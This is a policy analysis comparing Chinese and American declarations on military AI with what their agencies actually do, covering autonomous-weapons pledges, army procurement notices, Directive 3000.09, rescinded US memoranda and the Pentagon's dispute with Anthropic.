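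Researchers seem to have run few surveys or experiments on whether people expect a rival to comply with an AI agreement, and even fewer on what officials expect. It would be most useful to ask American and Chinese officials how likely the other side would be to keep a specified pledge with no inspection, with declarations of chip stocks, and with visits to data centres. The differences between the answers would show how much each arrangement reassures officials, which a general question about trust cannot show. Officials might not answer frankly even in an anonymous survey, and few serving officials in either country would be free to take part.

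## China's declarations on AI compared with the conduct of its agencies

Specific Chinese pledges on AI are hard to find, which makes it difficult for a researcher to ask officials how likely China is to keep one. Chinese diplomats have submitted papers on autonomous weapons since 2016, but most of the sentences that sound like promises begin with "countries need to" or "all countries should". They recommend a rule for everyone without stating that China already follows it.

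### What the declarations leave permitted

China's best-known position concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. Governments discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 13 April 2018, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of activist groups, welcomed China onto its list of countries calling for a ban but reported, after asking the delegation what the ban would cover, that the call was "limited to use only".

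China would therefore remain free to develop, build and stockpile the weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had a similar gap, since it banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but let states keep them, and several did. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) points out that, on the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The contest was consistent with the proposed ban. The ban's wording was narrow, but the delegation explained it when asked, so it's hard to call this deception.

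A few days earlier, the delegation had submitted a paper that defined the weapons by five traits. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) uses the same list to separate "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, carries out its whole task without human intervention or control, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. China suggested a treaty banning weapons with all five traits. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it stays under human control, can be suspended at any time, and complies with the laws of war.

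Hardly any general would want a weapon with all five traits, and the harder cases are weapons with only some of them. Every weapon at issue is lethal, and the other four traits can combine in 16 ways. A weapon with all four is unacceptable, while one with none of them, or with only the ability to learn, could qualify as acceptable. China did not say whether the other 13 combinations are acceptable. Some would make little sense as weapons, but one of them is a swarm that recognises tanks accurately, attacks them without human approval and cannot be recalled.

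China defended its narrow focus by arguing that a wider discussion would produce more disagreement and make any result less likely. This is a fair point, since the United States, Russia, Israel, France and Britain had all rejected a ban by 2018. China also described the five traits as a list that others could add to. Kania worried that banning only weapons with these traits would implicitly legitimise the rest. She noted that the 2011 edition of the Chinese army's own dictionary defined an AI weapon much more broadly, as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets.

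The foreign ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) covers more weapons but is less exact. In it, China calls for "relevant weapon systems" to be under human control, without defining "relevant", and for efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It also says countries should not seek "absolute military advantage", which does not rule out seeking a smaller one. The ministry calls for more self-restraint in AI research but assumes that countries will go on "developing advanced weapon systems". It repeated much of this in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the United Nations. China's *Working paper* (November 2025) added no new limit.

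The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is mainly about civilian AI. It asks developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and major countries to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI. Neither phrase rules out a particular model or weapon. China is more definite in opposing the use of AI for "manipulating public opinion, spreading disinformation" and interfering in other countries' affairs, a rule that an army could clearly break.

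None of the 13 points in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) deals with armed forces, so the plan restricts no military use of AI. It calls for risk assessments and testing, but it sets no limit on development and urges countries to "speed up" the construction of computing power and data centres.

Xi Jinping's own remarks have a similar balance. In April 2025, he told the Politburo that AI was "a strategic technology leading a new round of scientific and technological revolution", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot*. In July 2026, he gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, published as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). He spoke first about openness and innovation and then about risk, saying that AI must always be under human control, according to Daily News' *Xi offers four observations on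 AI development governanance* (2026). He used almost the same words in Shenzhen that November. This wording permits any system that somebody can plausibly claim to control, including one that picks targets for an officer to approve.

### Who speaks abroad and who acts

The foreign ministry's web page *Artificial Intelligence Issues* lists China's main AI declarations among the positions of the ministry's arms control department. The department represents China in Geneva and New York, but it does not buy weapons or run laboratories.

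The Cyberspace Administration of China, one of several civilian bodies that share authority over AI at home, regulates AI services offered to the public. It published its own copy of the 2023 initiative. A few weeks later one of its officials, Gao Lin, proposed using the initiative as a framework for technical standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. This is some evidence that a declaration written for foreigners was meant to affect domestic rules, although standards for companies don't bind the army.

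The industry ministry and the planning commission have recently begun to address foreigners too. CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* describes a plan on AI ethics that the industry ministry helped guide in July 2026. The planning commission and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation on the same day. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that the cooperation plan covers eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development. The Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023 to direct research policy, ranks above the ministries and publishes very little.

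The army answers to the Central Military Commission, another party body, which Xi chairs, and the foreign minister has no authority over the army. The Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service, has its own uses for AI in espionage and surveillance and rarely explains them. A pledge made in Geneva can change what a drone brigade does only if the Central Military Commission issues an order to carry it out. Whether it has issued one for autonomous weapons is not public.

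The Chinese state can influence private laboratories even though they are not part of it. DeepSeek, the best known of them, was one of thirty main drafters of a national plan for data-security standards. The army also has other ways to get AI. A major general leads Qiyuan Lab, an AI laboratory in Beijing, and Chinese defence researchers adapted Llama, an openly available model from the American company Meta, for intelligence analysis and other military work, according to articles summarised by the Jamestown Foundation. Therefore, even if every Chinese AI company kept a promise of restraint, that would not guarantee much about the army.

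In the earlier example of four agencies, each could comply or disobey. Here some of them may never have received an instruction.

### A satellite, a balloon and the diplomats

On 11 January 2007, a Chinese missile destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite and scattered thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. *Aviation Week* broke the story six days later. The foreign ministry did not confirm the test until 23 January, and before then its officials had seemed unable to answer questions about it. Stephen Hadley, the American national security adviser, publicly wondered how high up the approval had gone.

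Bates Gill and Martin Kleiber argued in *China's Space Odyssey* (2007) that the army had probably not consulted important parts of the civilian bureaucracy before that year's anti-satellite test. Alternatively, the government may have feigned ignorance. Hu Jintao, then president, also chaired the Central Military Commission, and American intelligence had watched earlier tests of the missile, so it is difficult to believe that he knew nothing of the programme. Keeping quiet also gave Beijing time to see how others would react.

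The two readings partly concern different people. The ministry's 12-day silence is fairly good evidence that its diplomats were unprepared, because a ministry that expected the test would probably have had a statement ready. The silence is much weaker evidence about Hu, who could have approved the test without telling the diplomats. When China tested a missile interceptor in January 2010, Xinhua announced it within hours, so better coordination was possible when the leaders wanted it.

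The test didn't clearly break a Chinese promise either. China had long campaigned against weapons in space, and the draft treaty it proposed with Russia in 2008 would have banned placing weapons in orbit and using force against satellites. But it would not have banned developing or testing ground-based missiles that could hit a satellite. China's position in Geneva ten years later also covered use but not development.

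A more recent case is the Chinese balloon that crossed into Alaska in late January 2023 and then drifted over the continental United States. On 3 February, a day after the Pentagon disclosed it, China's foreign ministry expressed regret and called it a civilian airship, mainly for weather research, that had blown off course. American officials said it carried surveillance equipment and belonged to a military programme. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, postponed a trip to Beijing, and an American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February.

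That June, Joe Biden said Xi had not known where the balloon was. This is plausible, because its arrival wrecked a visit that Beijing had wanted. But Xi could have approved a programme of surveillance balloons without following the path of each one. The ministry's claim about weather research was false if the Americans were right about the equipment, though the diplomats may only have repeated what another agency told them. Biden's explanation was also convenient for both governments, which wanted to resume talks. The story in 1996 that Beijing knew nothing of the ring magnets had been convenient in much the same way.

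Both cases support the claim that the army and the diplomats are poorly coordinated, at least on timing and public explanation. Neither shows the army defying an order. Reforms since 2007 have given Xi more formal control over the army by strengthening the chairman of the Central Military Commission, so it would be harder for him to claim not to know about a large AI programme. But formal control has limits. In June 2024, the party expelled two former defence ministers, Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu, for taking bribes. Li had run the department that buys the army's weapons. If the charges were true, Xi's supervision had failed for years in the department that matters most to a pledge about weapons.

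Poor coordination weakens a diplomat's denial even if he never lies. Suppose that Chinese diplomats would hear about half of any breaches by the army, and would deny a breach only if they hadn't heard of one. An observer who starts out thinking that compliance and a breach are equally likely should respond to a denial by raising the probability of compliance to

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.67.

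If the diplomats would hear of only one breach in five, the figure is 0.56.

### What the army advertises for

The Chinese army publishes some of what it wants to buy. A unit describes a product in a request for proposals and later names the winner in an award notice. Researchers at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, have collected thousands of both.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 award notices for AI-related goods and services that the army published between January 2023 and December 2024. The 2,090 notices that gave a value came to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The total is tiny compared with a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations. The top winners were mostly state-owned companies and institutes with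 long ties to the army, but close to three quarters of the 338 organisations with at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership.

The number of notices rose by 20 per cent, from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although McFaul and colleagues give the increase as 16 per cent. The army may have been buying more AI or publishing more of what it bought. An earlier CSET study found 343 AI-related equipment contracts in more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, but that sample included state-owned defence companies, so comparing the totals doesn't give a reliable rate of growth.

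Some of the purchases were for combat. The South China Morning Post's *China's growing civilian-defence AI ties will challenge US, report says* cites a Chengdu drone maker that sold the army a full combat system, and a leading Beijing university hired to improve how groups of drones coordinate and find targets.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. Army units wanted programs that gather intelligence and suggest decisions to commanders, software that recognises targets in satellite images and video, sonar analysis to find submarines, and algorithms to track satellites. One request was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments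 more than finished weapons.

These requests do not show that China has broken its declarations on autonomous weapons. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, not attacking them. But they expose an ambiguity in the 2022 working paper. China argued there that autonomy in a reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern because it is outside the "killing chain", yet two paragraphs later it listed observation as part of that chain. Software that finds a target for a missile could therefore count as inside or outside the chain.

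Probasco and colleagues add that the army values decision-support programs partly because it sees weaknesses in its own officers. An officer whose superiors trust the program more than they trust him may approve whatever it recommends. The weapon would still be under human control in the sense China's declarations use. The same problem could arise in the many other armies that use such programs.

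The deepfake requests are harder to reconcile with China's stated opposition to using AI to manipulate public opinion. One unit wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" that would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, replace people's faces and generate false scenes. Another request was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet.

China could offer several defences. The army also asked for tools to detect deepfakes, and a request to buy a tool does not prove that the army used it. Beijing regards Tibet as an internal matter, while the sentence in the 2023 initiative is mostly about other countries, though the ten languages make a purely domestic purpose unlikely. Some requests may also predate the initiative, which appeared ten months into the period, and Probasco and colleagues do not date them individually. The unit advertised in public, which makes both a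 secret order and deliberate disobedience less likely. Perhaps nobody told the unit that the initiative's sentence about civilian AI applied to it.

Procurement studies that rely on the army's public notices miss secret contracts, which probably include the most sensitive projects. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons and set aside most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later study. Their finding that few requests involved attacking a target is therefore weak evidence of whether China is building autonomous weapons. They did not count requests by type because many were too vague to classify. In the space requests, the Chinese word for "target" may mean only an object that a sensor has detected. A language model translated the requests, and the researchers compared the translations with the Chinese text. Outsiders can't easily do the same because the requests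 are no longer online and the team withholds its references to them as sensitive, though it invites readers to ask.

Figures from commercial intelligence firms need more caution. Datenna, which sells data on Chinese organisations, advertises that Xi'an Jiaotong University won 82 of 114 bids for "intelligent combat", and that the army's AI chip procurement did not fall significantly after the American export controls of 2022. On the same page, it offers a product demonstration and mentions that defence agencies use its services. The figures may be right, but a firm that sells warnings about China has a reason to choose striking ones. Without the full report, a reader can't tell how Datenna defined a bid or an intelligent combat project. A tender for chips also doesn't show that anyone delivered them.

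### Four explanations of current policy

Chinese leaders talk about keeping AI under control while urging its wider use, and Chinese laboratories have limited access to the most advanced chips. Observers explain the leaders' position in four ways. The leaders may sincerely fear the risks, or want to look more responsible than the United States. They may be presenting limits imposed by a chip shortage as deliberate restraint, or they may care more about useful applications than about general AI, meaning systems that could do most intellectual work as well as people.

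The explanations can overlap. A government that wants diplomatic credit may also fear AI, and a shortage of chips would make applications look more attractive. But the explanations lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What to expect if many more advanced chips arrive | What to expect inside China |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about risk | Larger models, with tests or limits that delay some of them | Binding orders to the army, and action against reckless laboratories |
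| Diplomatic positioning | The same declarations, whatever the laboratories do | Little effort to put the declarations into practice |
| Shortage of chips | A rapid rise in the size of training runs | Heavy spending on chips and repeated complaints about supply |
| Priority on applications | Most of the new chips used to run services for businesses and the public | Money and targets for adoption, and less support for the largest models |

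The setting of Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai does not show whether the speech was diplomatic positioning or reflected real fear of AI, because leaders with either motive would want a large stage. The case for positioning is easy to make. Xi attended the Shanghai conference in person for the first time, and Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, describes his speech as diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance. DigiChina's *Forum*, in which specialists discussed the speech, calls the conference a crucial venue for Beijing to present an alternative model of AI development.

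The best argument that China's declarations are sincere is that its leaders want to keep control of their weapons. In 2018, Kania thought it unlikely that the Chinese army would release fully autonomous killer robots, because its commanders insist on central control and hesitate to give even their own subordinates much freedom. The technology was much weaker then, but the motive has probably lasted, since the party depends on the army for survival and has good reason to want weapons it can switch off. This makes the Chinese statements on human control more believable, but it gives no reason to expect restraint in surveillance, deepfakes or targeting software that officers can switch off.

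The chip shortage explains the size of Chinese models better than it explains the declarations. The 2025 action plan calls for faster construction of computing power, and the 2026 cooperation plan includes better access to it. Neither plan suggests that the government has chosen to use less. Probasco and colleagues also found signs that the army wants advanced chips designed in America. If Chinese laboratories train smaller models than American ones, that should not count as keeping a promise, because no Chinese declaration described here promises to limit model size. Official claims are a poor guide to the shortage. In 2024, the industry ministry exaggerated a breakthrough in chipmaking machinery, according to an article that the Jamestown Foundation summarises.

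The civilian plans are good evidence that the government prioritizes applications. The 2025 action plan names manufacturing, health care, education and farming, and never mentions general AI. The army's many small, short projects seem to have the same focus. But the laboratories do not always share the government's priorities. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said his company is aiming for general AI.

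On this evidence, much of what China's diplomats publish is probably positioning, while its ministries and companies are driven more by interest in applying AI and by the chip shortage. Senior leaders may be sincerely concerned about risk while most of the people who write contracts are not yet.

If Washington let Nvidia sell China chips much better than the H200, observers could help test whether China's concern about AI is sincere by watching whether its laboratories began far larger training runs within a year or used the chips mainly to serve customers. The comparison would be less clear if some laboratories already had smuggled chips. A rise in training would also not rule out sincere concern, because a cautious government might still want large models and insist on testing them.

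The army's own purchasing documents could be a more direct test of the promise about human control. The 2021 position paper calls for efforts to ensure that people can suspend a weapon at any time. If a unit buying attack drones took this seriously, its specification would require a way to stop the drone after launch, and probably a test that the stop command still works under radio jamming. Such a requirement would cost money and be written for Chinese engineers rather than foreign diplomats. CSET plans to publish separate work on the army's requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, where the requirement would be most likely to appear.

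## American declarations on AI compared with the conduct of its agencies

China's military leadership may have ordered its forces to keep autonomous weapons under human control, but outsiders cannot read any such order. The American equivalent has been public since 2012. The current version is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive on how the armed forces must design, test and approve weapons that can choose their own targets. It is much more precise than anything China has published on the subject, but it allows more than many people assume.

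### A rule that allows autonomous weapons

The directive requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to some news reports, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the setting. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive made clear what level was appropriate.

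An officer can exercise judgement by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, and leave the individual targets to the software. The officer in the earlier example, who approved a square on the map every morning, might comply with the directive. It would require his drone to stay within the square and the hours he intended, or else to stop or ask for instructions.

Much of the restraint comes from requiring senior officials to approve a weapon. Before formal development, an autonomous weapon needs the approval of the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research. Before troops receive it, the vice chairman and the under secretary for policy must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. Some types are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a ship or base by shooting at incoming missiles. The deputy secretary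 can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* criticises this waiver as a loophole.

It is hard to tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to undergo it. Breaking Defense (2023) gave two possible explanations, that no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or that the Pentagon had granted waivers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon.

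The directive's scope is narrower than its title suggests. It excludes cyber capabilities, so an AI agent that shut down a foreign power grid would need no senior review under it. It binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA, which has flown armed drones for more than two decades. It may also not cover a weapon made up of several programs. If one program finds targets, a second ranks them and a third assigns a missile, each might not count as an autonomous weapon on its own. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that treating the whole chain as a weapon would require a new definition. China's working paper is unclear about the same chain.

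### A doctrine that changed without an announcement

Pentagon officials sometimes promise more in public than the directive requires. In June 2026 one told Bloomberg News that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. He was answering questions for *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which revealed that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. A new chapter of the doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

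The official's assurance and the doctrine can both be true, since he was describing the present and the new chapter concerns the future. Foreign planners therefore have no promise about the next ten years. Whether the assurance is true also depends on what counts as AI. The Phalanx gun, which has defended American warships since about 1980, can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, but few people would call its software AI.

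The doctrine also affects how to read the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen seven months later. If a person who monitors an AI system counts as "involved" in its decisions, the understanding changes nothing in the new chapter, but if he has to approve each action, the chapter should have been amended after the meeting. The document is unclassified but unpublished, so outsiders will probably need another leak to find out whether it was amended.

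American officials have openly acknowledged that this restraint is conditional. According to the Congressional Research Service, they have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The vagueness of China's declarations therefore works against China, because American planners who cannot tell what Beijing has renounced may assume it has renounced very little.

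### Promises that lasted until the next president

In October 2023, Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. It did not limit what they could build. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His AI Action Plan that July called for fewer regulations and faster construction of data centres.

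In November 2023, the State Department published a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomous systems. It is not legally binding. Governments that endorse it agree that senior officials should oversee high-risk uses and that armed forces should test AI systems and be able to switch them off. An earlier draft also asked states to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the final text left that out. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration. The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn from it, but it declined to sign the REAIM declaration in February 2026, showing little enthusiasm for such texts.

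The clearest prohibitions came in a framework that the Biden administration issued with its *National Security Memorandum on AI* in October 2024. The framework forbade agencies to use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained supervision. It also barred them from removing a human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

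Trump withdrew all of this on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", and orders faster adoption of AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It forbids using AI for unlawful surveillance and makes commanders accountable for its use, but it does not mention nuclear weapons. The nuclear statement that Biden and Xi made in November 2024 is separate and, as far as anyone knows, still stands, but an American rule that put it into practice has been rescinded. Congress also declared in 2024 that AI should not weaken the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The classified annex that the memorandum orders may contain something similar.

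Experts disagree about how much the June memorandum changed. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found more continuity than change in the policy itself, but doubted that everyone would trust this White House to carry it out. The privacy group EPIC dismissed the language on rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The next version of Directive 3000.09 might help settle the argument. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December, though an unpublished one may exist.

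All of these changes are reversals in the sense used so far, and nothing suggests that Biden's officials were lying when they made the promises. They made those promises through instruments that a president or defence secretary can cancel without asking Congress, so a careful foreign observer could have seen in 2024 that most of them might not survive the election.

### No brakes, and an accord

On 26 September 2026, the day after Xi left Washington, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). The same day he signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, in which the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech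 firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

Trump's statement that he will not slow AI development can be reconciled with the accord. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures without slowing the company down, and nothing in the accord as reported caps the size or ability of a model. Foreign governments should therefore believe the statement. Trump has repeated it to different audiences, including Xi's, and it matches what his administration does.

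The accord deserves less weight because signing it required little of the companies and may have helped them avoid legislation. But by the autumn of 2027, outsiders should be able to see which companies have appointed an auditor and whether it has published anything critical.

| Commitment | What it required or asked for | Who can end it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 version) | Human judgement, testing and senior review | The Defense Department | Apparently in force, with an update due |
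| Executive order on AI (October 2023) | Reports on the largest training runs | The president | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Political Declaration (November 2023) | Oversight, testing and a means of switching systems off | Each state, for itself | No known American withdrawal |
| National security framework (October 2024) | No use of AI for listed purposes | The president | Rescinded in June 2026 |
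| White House accord (September 2026) | Company controls and outside auditors | Each signatory, for itself | New and voluntary |

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The administration was trying to drive Anthropic out of government work seven months before the company's chief executive signed an accord with the president. The dispute shows what the Pentagon would not promise in a contract, which is more informative than its statements to reporters.

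On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The order implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using the company's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop both limits, and the company refused.

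Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Anthropic's Claude. Hegseth sought to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) outlines the dispute, and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, adds that the Pentagon turned to other suppliers.

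It is tempting to conclude that the Pentagon wanted to put Claude in charge of weapons. A department with such a plan would certainly have resisted the limits. But a department without one might also have resisted, since no army wants a supplier to decide which lawful operations it may carry out, or to withdraw its software in the middle of one. Suppose that an observer thinks it as likely as not that the Pentagon has such a plan, and that it would reject the limits with probability 0.9 if it did and 0.6 if it didn't. The refusal raises the probability of a plan to

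0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

That is a small change for such a public dispute. The numbers are invented, but the refusal would be damning only if the figure were much lower than 0.6, and the Pentagon's objection to supplier vetoes seems genuine. Its attempt to punish the company went well beyond that objection, since it could have let the contract lapse. It may have wanted to discourage other companies from asking for the same terms.

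Since American policy allows autonomous weapons, "any lawful use" includes them. By June the Pentagon was telling reporters that its AI did not choose or strike targets, yet a few months earlier it had refused to keep a very similar limit in a contract, where the company could have enforced it. Accepting the limit would have meant giving up some freedom of action, which tends to persuade foreigners. Because the Pentagon refused, they have only its description of current practice, a practice it can change.

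The June memorandum then made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policy, subject to exceptions of up to a year. A foreigner who reads a laboratory's published rules on military use can no longer assume that the American armed forces follow them when using its model. Before 2026, those rules were at least a partial check that the government did not control.

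Nguyen thinks the dispute left open who decides what is lawful. The company, the executive branch, the courts and Congress all have some claim to decide. The wording matters to an outside observer because "lawful" may mean only what the executive's own lawyers have approved, often in secret opinions.

### Whom an American promise covers

No American statement of restraint covers every body that could act against it. The directive applies to the Defense Department, and the accord to six companies. The Commerce Department restricts the sale of chips abroad, and its standards institute tested models under Biden with the companies' consent. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The intelligence agencies follow the June memorandum, but the policies that apply it to their work are mostly not public. If each body has its own rule,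 an act that breaches the spirit of one body's promise may be legal for another. The CIA kept its toxins after Nixon's renunciation partly through reasoning of this sort.

A government's statement can bind a company it does not direct only if a law, a licence or a contract gives it the means. Otherwise the statement is a prediction about what the company will do. The American government has used some of these means. Biden's order required laboratories to submit reports, and export controls limit where Nvidia can sell its best chips. But in an order of 2 June, Trump chose a voluntary regime for the most capable models, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. If he promised Xi that no American laboratory would train a model above a certain size, he would probably need legislation to keep the promise.

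In the Anthropic case, a company renounced something its government wanted to keep as an option, whereas the usual worry is that a company will do what its government has renounced. A foreign observer who mistook the company's policy for the government's would have thought the United States more restrained than it was. One who treated an executive's boast about a new model as military policy would have thought the country less restrained than it was.

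Observers can make a similar mistake about official bodies. On 19 November 2024, three days after Biden and Xi announced their nuclear statement, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent Congress its annual report. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI at least as good as people at all intellectual work. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in secret, so a Chinese planner could easily have taken the phrase to mean that the nuclear statement was a diversion.

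The commission only advises Congress, and neither Congress nor Biden adopted the proposal, so such a planner would have been wrong to treat it as a decision. He could still fairly ask whether American leaders were starting to favour the idea. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme of AI for scientific research, and in his order he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The programme is public and its stated aims are mostly scientific, although the June memorandum also assigns it national security work.

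Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a real American project of this kind would alarm rivals and might provoke them to sabotage it. If they are right, careless talk about such a project is also risky, because a rival has to decide how to respond before it can be sure whether the project exists.

### What outsiders can check

American budgets are fairly informative about particular AI projects, unlike Chinese ones. The directive relies heavily on testing, so the testing budget is a guide to how seriously the Pentagon takes the directive. The Arms Control Association reported that in 2026 the Pentagon proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two thirds. Congress may not agree, but the proposal is a bad sign, since the office would have to test more autonomous weapons with far fewer people. Secret budgets are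 less informative. The government publishes the total for intelligence, recently around $100 billion a year, but very little about how agencies spend it.

Congress receives reports on autonomous weapons that the public does not see. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and must report to them every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defence act for 2026 also requires it to tell Congress of any waiver. A foreign government will rarely see these reports, but it can watch how members of both parties behave after reading them. If a hostile committee does not object, that is mild evidence that the Pentagon has kept to its rules, assuming the report was honest and the committee was paying attention.

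Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, can demand documents that journalists never see. Their independence has looked weaker since January 2025, when Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them, including the Defense Department's. Courts can make the government defend its reasons, as in Anthropic's lawsuit, but they rule only on the dispute before them and usually defer to claims of military secrecy.

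A leak can reveal an agency's plans within days. On 30 November 2026, the officials setting up a new Autonomous Warfare Command sent a one-page memo to senior commanders. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) published its contents two days later. The command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. According to the memo, if Congress does not grant the powers the command needs, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

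The memo doesn't show a broken promise, because a command that buys and operates drones can follow the directive. But it gives outsiders an Army plan to watch. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army has said it will speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028. The phrase might mean only a driverless rocket launcher whose crew still picks the targets. If it means a launcher that picks its own targets, the weapon should need two senior approvals or a waiver, unless it is exempt, and members of Congress should hear about it.

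The speed of this leak is weak evidence of how soon a secret programme would become public. Hegseth had announced the command in a speech in September, and the memo went to officials across the department. The targeting doctrine, which was also unclassified, took about two months to reach a journalist. A project known to a few dozen people with special clearances could stay hidden far longer.

### Whether open governments are easier to believe

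Political scientists have long argued that democracies make more believable promises. *Reliable Partners* (Charles Lipson, 2003) attributed this to their openness to outside scrutiny and the constitutional limits on their leaders. *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch, 2004) argued in reply that elections bring to power people who never wanted the commitment, and found democracies less reliable when their allies went to war. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009), however, found that when a leader with different supporters took over, autocracies became more likely to break alliance promises, while democracies hardly changed.

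That last result is reassuring about treaties, but most American promises on AI are much easier to drop. Suppose an observer gives an open government's promise a 0.8 chance of being true when it is made and a closed government's 0.6. In each four-year term, the open government has a 0.3 chance of dropping its policy, and the closed one has a 0.1 chance. After one term, the chance that the promise was true and is still policy is 0.56 for the open government and 0.54 for the closed one. After two terms, it is 0.39 for the open government and 0.49 for the closed one.

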